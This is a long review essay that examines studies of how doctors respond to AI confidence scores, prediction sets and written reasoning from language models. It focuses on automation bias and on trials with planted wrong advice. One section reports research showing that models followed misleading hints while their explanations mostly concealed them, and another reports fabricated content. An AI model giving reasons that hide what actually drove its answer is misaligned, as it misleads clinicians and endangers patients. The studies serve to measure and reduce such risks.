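*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong. Developers can often reduce this overconfidence by dividing every raw score by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the confidence in pneumonia from 84% to 63% without changing the diagnosis. But developers choose the constant to fit past cases, so it may not suit a different hospital's patients.

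### Skin cancer probabilities in 2020

In an early and influential study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared four diagnostic aids. They trained a network to sort pigmented skin growths into seven categories, three of them malignant, and recruited 302 participants from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Participants diagnosed each image without help and then again with one of the aids: the AI's probabilities for all seven categories, its probability that the growth was malignant, similar images with known diagnoses, or the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each category.

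Showing participants the AI's probabilities for all seven categories raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing them the malignancy probability or similar images did not improve it. For the malignancy probability, this may be because participants had to name one of the seven categories, and an 84% chance of malignancy still leaves three possible. The researchers note that the malignancy probability may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

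*AI, Take the Wheel* cites this study as evidence that doctors diagnose more accurately with AI that displays its confidence than with AI that doesn't. The study doesn't fully support this claim, because no participant saw the AI's diagnosis without a number. Some or all of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning which category the AI ranked first.

The researchers then tested faulty advice on 155 participants. When the network gave the right category the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong category had the highest. Participants had a median gain of 9.5 percentage points with normal advice and a median loss of 6.3 points with faulty advice. The researchers tested faulty advice only with the seven-category display, so the results don't show whether another format would have protected people better.

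The switch presumably also left the confidence pattern intact, so that an image with 90% on the right answer now had 90% on a wrong one. If so, the probabilities did not help distinguish the planted errors from correct advice. In the main experiment, participants changed their diagnosis more often when the AI gave its top category a much higher probability than the one they had chosen. This is a sensible way to use calibrated probabilities, but it makes confident errors especially persuasive.

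A related failure could arise without anyone tampering with the output. The network identified the correct category 53.9% of the time on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, compared with 76.2% on its usual test images. The patients' photographs included poor-quality images and types of growth missing from its training data.

### Adding probabilities step by step

Unlike the skin cancer study, an experiment by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, did include a plain diagnosis. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Participants completed five rounds of ten images:

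1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis
3. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes
4. the same, with the suspected tumour's location
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked in the location

Accuracy was higher with AI than without it. Adding the probabilities to the plain diagnosis changed accuracy by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. In the two rounds that added the location, accuracy was about seven points lower than with the plain diagnosis. The probabilities didn't significantly change trust in the AI or agreement with it, but participants rated the AI as less accurate when they saw them.

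These comparisons are weak because the order of the rounds was fixed. By the fourth round, participants may have been tired, or the images may have been harder. The researchers also didn't separate right advice from wrong advice. Their AI was about 81% accurate, so a typical round would have contained only two wrong diagnoses, and we can't infer much from the averages about how often clinicians caught them.

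Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined the confidence scores more closely, apparently using the same 28 clinicians. They classed scores of 90% or more as high and the rest as low, and compared both with the round in which participants saw only a diagnosis. When confidence was low, participants trusted and agreed with the AI less and took longer to decide. Clinicians should respond to a warning this way, but low-confidence images are probably harder to read, so participants might have hesitated over them even without seeing a score.

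The paper's abstract also reports that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. The results don't support this well. The rise in trust was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.17). The estimated fall in accuracy was 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). Oddly, only the much smaller fall is statistically significant, so the authors may have swapped two entries in their table. If they did, the real finding could be that clinicians were less accurate on images that were also difficult for the AI.

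### Definite and probabilistic wording

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested probabilities and explanations together and separated the results for right and wrong advice. The participants were 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each answered 15 exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs, one of them correct. The advice came from the language model GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly.

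The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four groups. Half saw definite advice, such as "AI recommends medication B". The other half saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. Within each half, some students also saw the model's written reasoning.

Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before the advice and again after it. The payment for each answer, in yuan, was 2 − Σⱼ(*p*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ)², where *p*ⱼ is the share given to drug *j* and *x*ⱼ is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the others. Under this rule, students earned the most on average by reporting what they really believed. The researchers defined accuracy as the share that a student gave to the correct drug:

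| Advice format | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definite, no explanation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Definite, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilistic, no explanation | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Probabilistic, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

When the advice came without an explanation, probabilistic wording lowered students' accuracy by 3.3 points if the advice was right and raised it by 7.8 points if it was wrong. Because the advice was right about three times as often as it was wrong, these effects nearly cancelled out (average accuracy was 67.7% against 68.1%). Whether the wording is worth using depends on how much harm the wrong drugs would have done, which the study didn't measure.

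Explanations had the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowering it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, across both wordings. The drop was largest among students whose first choice had been the correct drug. After wrong advice, they gave that drug 35.7% on average if they saw no explanation and 21.3% if they saw one.

Khanna and colleagues expected probabilities to limit this damage but concluded that they made it worse, because explanations lowered accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points with probabilistic wording and 3.1 points with definite wording. Even so, when the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities and an explanation did better (11.6%) than students who saw definite advice, with an explanation (7.3%) or without one (10.4%). Accuracy without explanations was also higher with probabilistic wording, so the relative losses differed little,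 at 36% with probabilistic wording and 30% with definite wording.

Another measure is more favourable to the researchers' view. From each student's change of mind, they calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify it. A student who moves from 30% to 85% on the recommended drug is acting as if the AI were right about 77% of the time:

implied odds that the AI is right = (0.85 × 0.70) / (4 × 0.30 × 0.15) ≈ 3.3, or 77%

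The 4 is the number of other drugs the AI could have recommended. By this measure, a student over-relied on the AI if the implied accuracy exceeded the true 73%. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, 63.5% of responses to probabilistic advice showed over-reliance, compared with 75.8% for definite advice. With an explanation, the figures were 76.2% and 77.0%, so most of the benefit of giving probabilities disappeared. However, the evidence that explanations affected over-reliance differently for the two formats is weak (p < 0.10).

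It is also unclear whether the percentages themselves protected anyone, because the probabilistic advice also named a second drug, which may often have been right when the first was wrong. Students might have done just as well with "B, or possibly A". Khanna and colleagues argue that both formats carry the same information, but that is true only if the AI divides the remaining probability evenly among the other four drugs, and their display assigned all of it to one. Testing the effect of the percentages would require two more groups, one shown two drugs without numbers and one shown a single drug with its probability.

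GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. According to the paper's policy analysis, the model was more than 85% confident on about half of the questions, and it was right on 74.4% of those, barely above its overall accuracy. A student who rechecked only the less confident answers would have done little better than one who chose answers to recheck at random. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well students would use a confidence score that reliably distinguished right advice from wrong.

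### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor still has to combine even a well-calibrated number with her own judgement. Suppose she thought pneumonia and heart failure equally likely before seeing the X-ray, and a shadow on the lung makes her 75% sure of pneumonia. The AI also gives pneumonia 75%. If the AI had used separate evidence, she could multiply the odds (3:1 × 3:1 = 9:1) and be 90% sure. But if the AI's 75% comes from the same shadow, it adds little, and she should stay close to 75%. If she multiplies the odds anyway and the shadow is misleading, she will be more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

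*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and also gave them too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. These errors can have opposite effects, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would correct only one of them.

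Clinicians and AI systems may also have difficulty with the same cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners tended to be less confident in the cases where they wrongly changed their decisions because of bad AI advice. The AI's output was often unstable in those cases too. Showing the AI's uncertainty might have stopped some examiners from following the bad advice, and the researchers suggest testing this.

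### Recent trials with clinicians

Few trials in 2025 and 2026 have tested uncertainty displays with clinicians, and fewer still have involved unsafe treatment advice. One of the closest is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, October 2026). Twenty radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Some estimates matched the opinion of two radiologists, and others were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

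Residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a routine annual scan, in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. The most dangerous errors were low estimates for cancers, where residents early in their training chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. Each of these last two figures comes from only 25 decisions, but the difference is large.

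The residents had less confidence in the AI's estimate when it was wrong (a median of 2 out of 5) than when it was right (4). Some may have doubted a wrong estimate and still let it influence the patient's care. The study had no cases without an estimate, so it can't show how much worse residents did than they would have done alone, or whether the number or its interpretation misled them.

Smaller differences in an AI's stated confidence may have little effect on how physicians judge their own diagnoses or the AI. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), the experiment that compared boxes and similar images as explanations for AI advice on chest X-rays, also varied the AI's confidence. The two levels were 65–79% and 80–94%, according to *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024). The experiment found no evidence that the higher level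 changed physicians' confidence in their diagnoses or how useful they found the AI.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of AI predictions and uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, which made the mistakes look reliable. For those predictions, adding an explanation of the model's uncertainty had mixed effects. In four responses, experts reported more confidence in the prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts, although shared doubts ought to be a reason to check again.

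An uncertainty display can also make clinicians quicker and more trusting, which is good only if the AI is right. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed AI-drawn outlines on spinal scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure measures whether they caught more of the badly drawn outlines.

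Hedged wording, by contrast, may make people more suspicious of AI advice without helping them recognise errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research not specific to clinicians, describes a finding that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept AI answers, but no more accurate. The same review reports that an AI's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence does. A clinician who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right may therefore pay little attention when its confidence drops to 60%.

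### Prediction sets and dose ranges

Another way to express uncertainty is to list every diagnosis that the model can't reasonably rule out. Conformal prediction builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a common version, developers take past patients with known diagnoses and score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. With 99 past patients and a 90% target, they use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If it is 0.85, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15% goes into a new patient's set. A patient with 62% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 8% for chronic lung disease would get a set containing the first two.

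*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets an example set containing diseases B and D as meaning there is a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. This is slightly too strong for an individual patient, because the guarantee is that sets contain the right answer for 95% of patients overall, provided that new patients resemble past ones. If 50 patients in 1,000 have melanoma, the sets could omit melanoma for all 50 and still meet the 95% target.

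Small samples weaken the guarantee further. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few past patients because the best-known guarantee holds for any sample size. But that guarantee holds only on average over all the samples a hospital might have drawn. A hospital that used 19 past patients to build 95% sets would have about a one in seven chance (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14) of getting sets that contain the right answer less than 90% of the time.

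A prediction set may show more clearly than a single percentage that several diagnoses fit the evidence. But according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), it is unclear how sets affect people's decisions compared with other displays, or how people should use them. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure looks the same whether the model gives them 50% each or 80% and 20%, even though a doctor might reasonably treat those patients differently.

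Confidence scores are harder to calibrate for doses than for diagnoses. Developers can calibrate the score for a diagnosis because a biopsy or later scan eventually shows whether the diagnosis was right. In sepsis, there is no known best dose to check a 90% range against. Developers could calibrate the range against the doses doctors gave, but then it would show only what doctors usually do.

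## Written reasoning from language models

Unlike a probability, a language model's written explanation contains claims that a doctor can check against the patient. However, the diagnosis may be wrong even if every claim is true, and the text may leave out what led the model to its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. A few other experiments come close to testing it.

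### How a model writes an explanation

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. If the model has already answered a question *q* with an answer *a*, the probability of an explanation made up of tokens *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on is:

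P(explanation) = P(*e*₁ | *q*, *a*) × P(*e*₂ | *q*, *a*, *e*₁) × P(*e*₃ | *q*, *a*, *e*₁, *e*₂) × …

When a language model gives its answer before its explanation, the answer influences every word of the explanation. After "pneumonia", the most likely text is an argument for pneumonia, because that is what usually followed such a diagnosis in the model's training text. The argument can be just as fluent if the patient has something else.

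In the system in *Fool Me Once?*, one part of the model picks a finding from the X-ray, and another part writes an explanation to fit the finding and the image. The second part learned from real radiology reports, so it tends to write what a radiologist would write after making that diagnosis.

Many models write step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This reasoning can affect the answer and often makes it more accurate. But the model also uses the question directly, so it may give the same answer whatever the reasoning contains. Users often don't see the full reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some products hide it or show a summary written by a smaller model.

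### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. A doctor can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because a correct and complete argument may have had no effect on the answer. Researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who steered models' answers with features of the prompt that the explanations never mentioned.

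In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found something similar with medical exam questions. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions, each with a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose the wrong option 74–85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A real patient's notes can contain a similar hint. If a referral letter suggests pneumonia, a model might adopt that diagnosis and then justify it by citing only the X-ray. The doctor would then mistake the letter's diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

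The same researchers removed reasoning steps one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a sound argument often survives the loss of one step. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, but the researchers report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. This is misleading because they compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to begin with.

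In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited the questions they gave to language models. One edited question asked which drug prevents *chronic* mountain sickness, but a small Llama model reasoned about *acute* mountain sickness and gave the same drug as before. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so the unchanged reasoning is more worrying than the unchanged answers. However, the models were mostly small or old, and the share of edits that changed neither reasoning nor answer ranged from 26% to 96% between them.

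Faithful reasoning doesn't reliably indicate a correct answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that models' correct clinical answers often had less faithful reasoning than their incorrect ones. The paper compares this to a student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. She will often be right but will miss the patient whose heart tracing suggests a different diagnosis.

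An unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor catch an error. If she reads that the lungs are clear but can see fluid, she has found a mistake, however the model reached its diagnosis. But she can't use such text to find a flaw in the model itself. In Jabbour's experiment, the heat maps for the age-biased pneumonia model highlighted bone, which was a possible clue to the flaw. If the model had instead produced written explanations learned from radiology reports, they would probably have described shadows in the lungs, as those reports do.

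### Text, heat maps and both together

*Fool Me Once?* studied 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four formats: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so each participant saw roughly six wrong findings per format.

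Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. An explanation can score well even if the finding is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a cloudy area at the base of the lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia when part of the lung has collapsed.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Compared with no explanation, text did the clearest harm when it described the X-ray mostly correctly but the AI's conclusion was wrong. Participants were then about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI.

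When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, text also had an advantage. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with a heat map, because participants tolerated a bad text more readily than a bad map. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% with the other versions. Across all cases, these gains and losses cancelled out, and none of the four versions produced significantly better accuracy.

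The combination of text and heat map worked best when explanations were good for correct findings and poor for wrong ones, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and 4.5 points over a heat map alone. In the opposite cases, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, although this could have been chance (p = 0.06). A hospital would see both kinds of case, and the balance could be quite different from the study's, because the researchers chose examples to spread the quality of explanations evenly. The combination therefore seems worth testing further, but mainly for systems whose explanations get visibly worse when their advice is wrong.

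Participants' preferences did not predict these results well. On average, they ranked text first and heat maps last. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same underlying model produced the findings for both.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable evidence for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

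The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
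| Cases where GPT-4's first answer was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

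Only step-by-step reasoning gave a statistically clear gain over no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also outperformed the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong advice don't support this conclusion when reasoning is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% without it. The percentages and group sizes imply that, across all wrong advice, the reasoning group followed it in 28 of 92 decisions (30%) and the single-diagnosis group in 34 of 120 (28%). Those decisions cover only four cases in one group and five in the other, and the cases differ, so the study could have missed a real difference of ten points in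 either direction.

At least five points of the 7.2-point advantage came from cases where GPT-4 was right. In the reasoning group, it was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed it at least 90.8% of the time, so these cases contributed at least 72.6 points to their accuracy (0.80 × 0.908). In the single-diagnosis group, they contributed at most 67.6 points (0.75 × 0.901). Part of the benefit arose because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step led it to one more right answer.

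Reasoning still had an advantage over the single diagnosis (p = 0.016) in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Reasoning may therefore have some benefit of its own, but this analysis doesn't show that it helps radiologists catch errors. The researchers also compared the formats using only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three, and found no significant advantage for reasoning. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases. Radiologists with AI got 90–96% of them right, so GPT-4 was probably right in all eight, and this comparison can't show how reasoning affects responses to wrong advice.

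The results also give little sign that radiologists checked the reasoning step by step. If they had, they should have been less willing to follow a correct diagnosis when the reasoning was flawed, but they followed it slightly more often (94.0% against 90.8%). The paper's own example contains such a flaw. GPT-4 correctly suggests a melanoma that started in the eye and has spread, but under the heading "Pathological Confirmation" it cites the removal of the eye to obtain tissue, although the case description doesn't say what the tissue showed. A radiologist who already suspects melanoma has little reason to object to the flaw.

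The "single diagnosis" averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with a short answer that sometimes gives reasons, and doesn't show what radiologists would do with a diagnosis alone.

Reasoning looks much safer than the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong first answers 63–80% of the time, although it showed the right diagnosis second in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first answer was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other options. This is plausible, but the list group also received wrong advice on more cases, and radiologists might have made the same mistake alone on some of those.

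The benefit was not confined to one kind of radiologist. Among the 57 who practised general radiology, those with reasoning outperformed those with the list (p = 0.011), and the advantage over the single diagnosis was borderline (p = 0.0504). The researchers also looked at 66 radiologists with a subspecialty, such as neuroradiology, on cases that matched it:

| Format | Subspecialists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | p-value |
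|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 13.0 | 0.003 |
| Single diagnosis | 7.9 | 0.057 |
| Ranked list | 3.7 | 0.35 |

These two sets of results only roughly compare generalists with subspecialists. At least 22 participants belong to both groups because they could select several fields, and the groups were scored on different cases. Both analyses also measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether subspecialists caught more of GPT-4's errors.

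A smaller experiment had a similar result for errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model improved the accuracy of 28 physicians, but adding the model's reasoning produced no significant further gain. The reasoning also failed to undo the effect of biased answers. This was partly inevitable, because the biased lists left out the correct disease and explaining them could hardly lead physicians to it.

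### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Some systems quote sources with their answers. This should make the advice easier to check, because a physician can read the passage and decide whether it supports the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the system's answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

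The researchers then looked at cases where the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the system's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept own right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported the advice were far more likely to switch to it, whether the advice was right or wrong. A cited passage cannot prove a wrong answer, but it can discuss the relevant disease or drug without settling the question. Chanda and colleagues suspect that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified.

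The study can't establish that the citations caused physicians to switch answers. The researchers didn't vary the citations' quality, and no group saw the system's answer without citations. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing that answer, so a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier both to see support in a passage and to switch. The 35% figure also comes from only 23 decisions. Still, these physicians had to inspect every source before deciding, which is more checking than is likely in a busy clinic, and in 15 of those 23 decisions they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

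### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can get more errors to study by planting them. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did this in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

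Three blinded physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence participants gave for and against each diagnosis. Participants averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the set that included errors, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

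These averages understate the effect of each error, because half the cases in the flawed set had sound advice. If physicians matched the other group on those three cases, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the drop among those who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

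However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from physicians lacking the help of a right answer, rather than being misled by a wrong one. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis both alone and with flawed advice still counts towards the difference.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time 72 trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations each physician saw contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and an estimate of each recommendation's accuracy, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Each estimate was an average of estimates from three language models from other families. Physicians who saw this information had reasoning scores 7.6 points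 higher than those who didn't (1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light has an advantage over the explanations in the other experiments, because it comes from models that did not produce the advice. But the planted errors probably make it look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made and that other models would not be expected to make. If a real case is so difficult that ChatGPT gets it wrong, the other three models may get it wrong too, and the light could be green. The trial also tested the two kinds of warning together, so it is unclear whether physicians needed the traffic light or only a reminder that the model makes mistakes.

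When an explanation appears may matter as well as what it contains. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from language models led physicians to defer particularly strongly when they saw the explanations before making their own judgement. In both the dermatology and the blood disease experiments, physicians answered alone first, which may have protected them from this effect.

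### Stronger models and rarer errors

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than today's. The radiologists saw output from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, and the X-ray explanations came from a small research model. The dermatologists' system ran on Llama 4 Scout. On questions drawn from newer case reports, that system had an error rate of 37.8% with Llama 4 Scout and 19.5% with GPT-5, and GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

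Serious errors already appear to be much rarer in some real uses than in the trials. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 responses to notes from African primary care. Some errors were glaring, such as expanding "FGC" ("fair general condition") to "female genital circumcision". Others were subtler, such as flagging an oxygen level as abnormal when it was normal for Nairobi's altitude.

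In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it. This is encouraging, but researchers would need a great many more cases to learn much about the detection of errors this rare.

Better models could make patients safer even if doctors become worse at catching errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000 and doctors catch 70% of the errors, so 60 get through. If a better model is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000 and doctors catch 30% of the errors, 14 get through.

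Doctors rejecting correct advice would then become the larger problem. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning did not follow 6–9% of its correct diagnoses. At that rate, with a model that is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, they would replace at least 59 correct diagnoses and fix at most 20 wrong ones. They would presumably learn to trust a better model more, but GPT-4 alone was already more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists it advised. Medical Economics describes research in which human double-checking significantly lowered performance on tasks where AI alone did better than people. A check could still be worthwhile if the few errors it catches are the dangerous ones, but none of these accuracy figures measure how dangerous an error is.

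The errors that remain in a stronger model may also be harder to spot, because they will probably fall more often on difficult cases, where a doctor has less knowledge to judge a well-written argument with. Doctors can question a language model, which may be an advantage. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the model often corrected its fabrications when cardiologists challenged it. But the cardiologist has to suspect an error first, and a model that readily changes its answers when challenged might also abandon correct ones.

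## How medical specialty changes the chance of catching an error

A specialist ought to be better than other doctors at catching wrong advice in her own field, but how much better depends on the mistake. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues planted in their 2025 trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test result that the physicians had never been given. A neurologist would probably reject this diagnosis at once, because the symptoms and antibodies are typical of myasthenia. A doctor who remembers little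 neurology could still notice that the test result was missing from the case information.

### What a specialty bundles together

Doctors in different specialties differ in much more than knowledge, but training in the particular task probably matters most for catching an error. A doctor's specialty is only a rough guide to that training. Emergency physicians often read chest X-rays, though with less training than radiologists, and a radiologist who mostly reads brain scans may be out of practice with lungs.

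Doctors in different specialties also make different kinds of decisions. A doctor reading an image has most of the evidence on the screen, while a doctor choosing a drug or dose has to predict how the patient will respond. Some decisions can also turn out right despite a wrong diagnosis. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) note in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* that, under UK guidelines, general practitioners (GPs) should refer a patient urgently if the chance of skin cancer is 3% or higher. A GP who wrongly thinks a melanoma is probably harmless may therefore still send the patient to a dermatologist in time.

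In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 420 family and internal medicine physicians to scenarios in which an AI tool advised on either a prescription or a referral. But they studied the physicians' confidence and opinions of the tool, which don't show whether physicians would catch more errors in one kind of decision than the other.

Some specialties may have no agreed right answer to check the advice against. A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma. But doctors still choose antidepressants largely by trial and error, and only about 42% to 53% of patients respond, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*.

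Specialties also differ in how quickly mistakes become apparent. A vasopressor overdose can show on the monitor within minutes, while the benefit of an antidepressant may not be evident for 4 to 12 weeks, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*. Even then, the outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose that 50% of patients fail to improve on a well-chosen antidepressant and 65% on a badly chosen one. If a psychiatrist believes that one in ten of the AI's recommendations is bad, follows one, and sees no improvement, she should raise her estimate that it was bad from 10% to only about 13%. She could therefore use a poor system for years without learning to distrust it.

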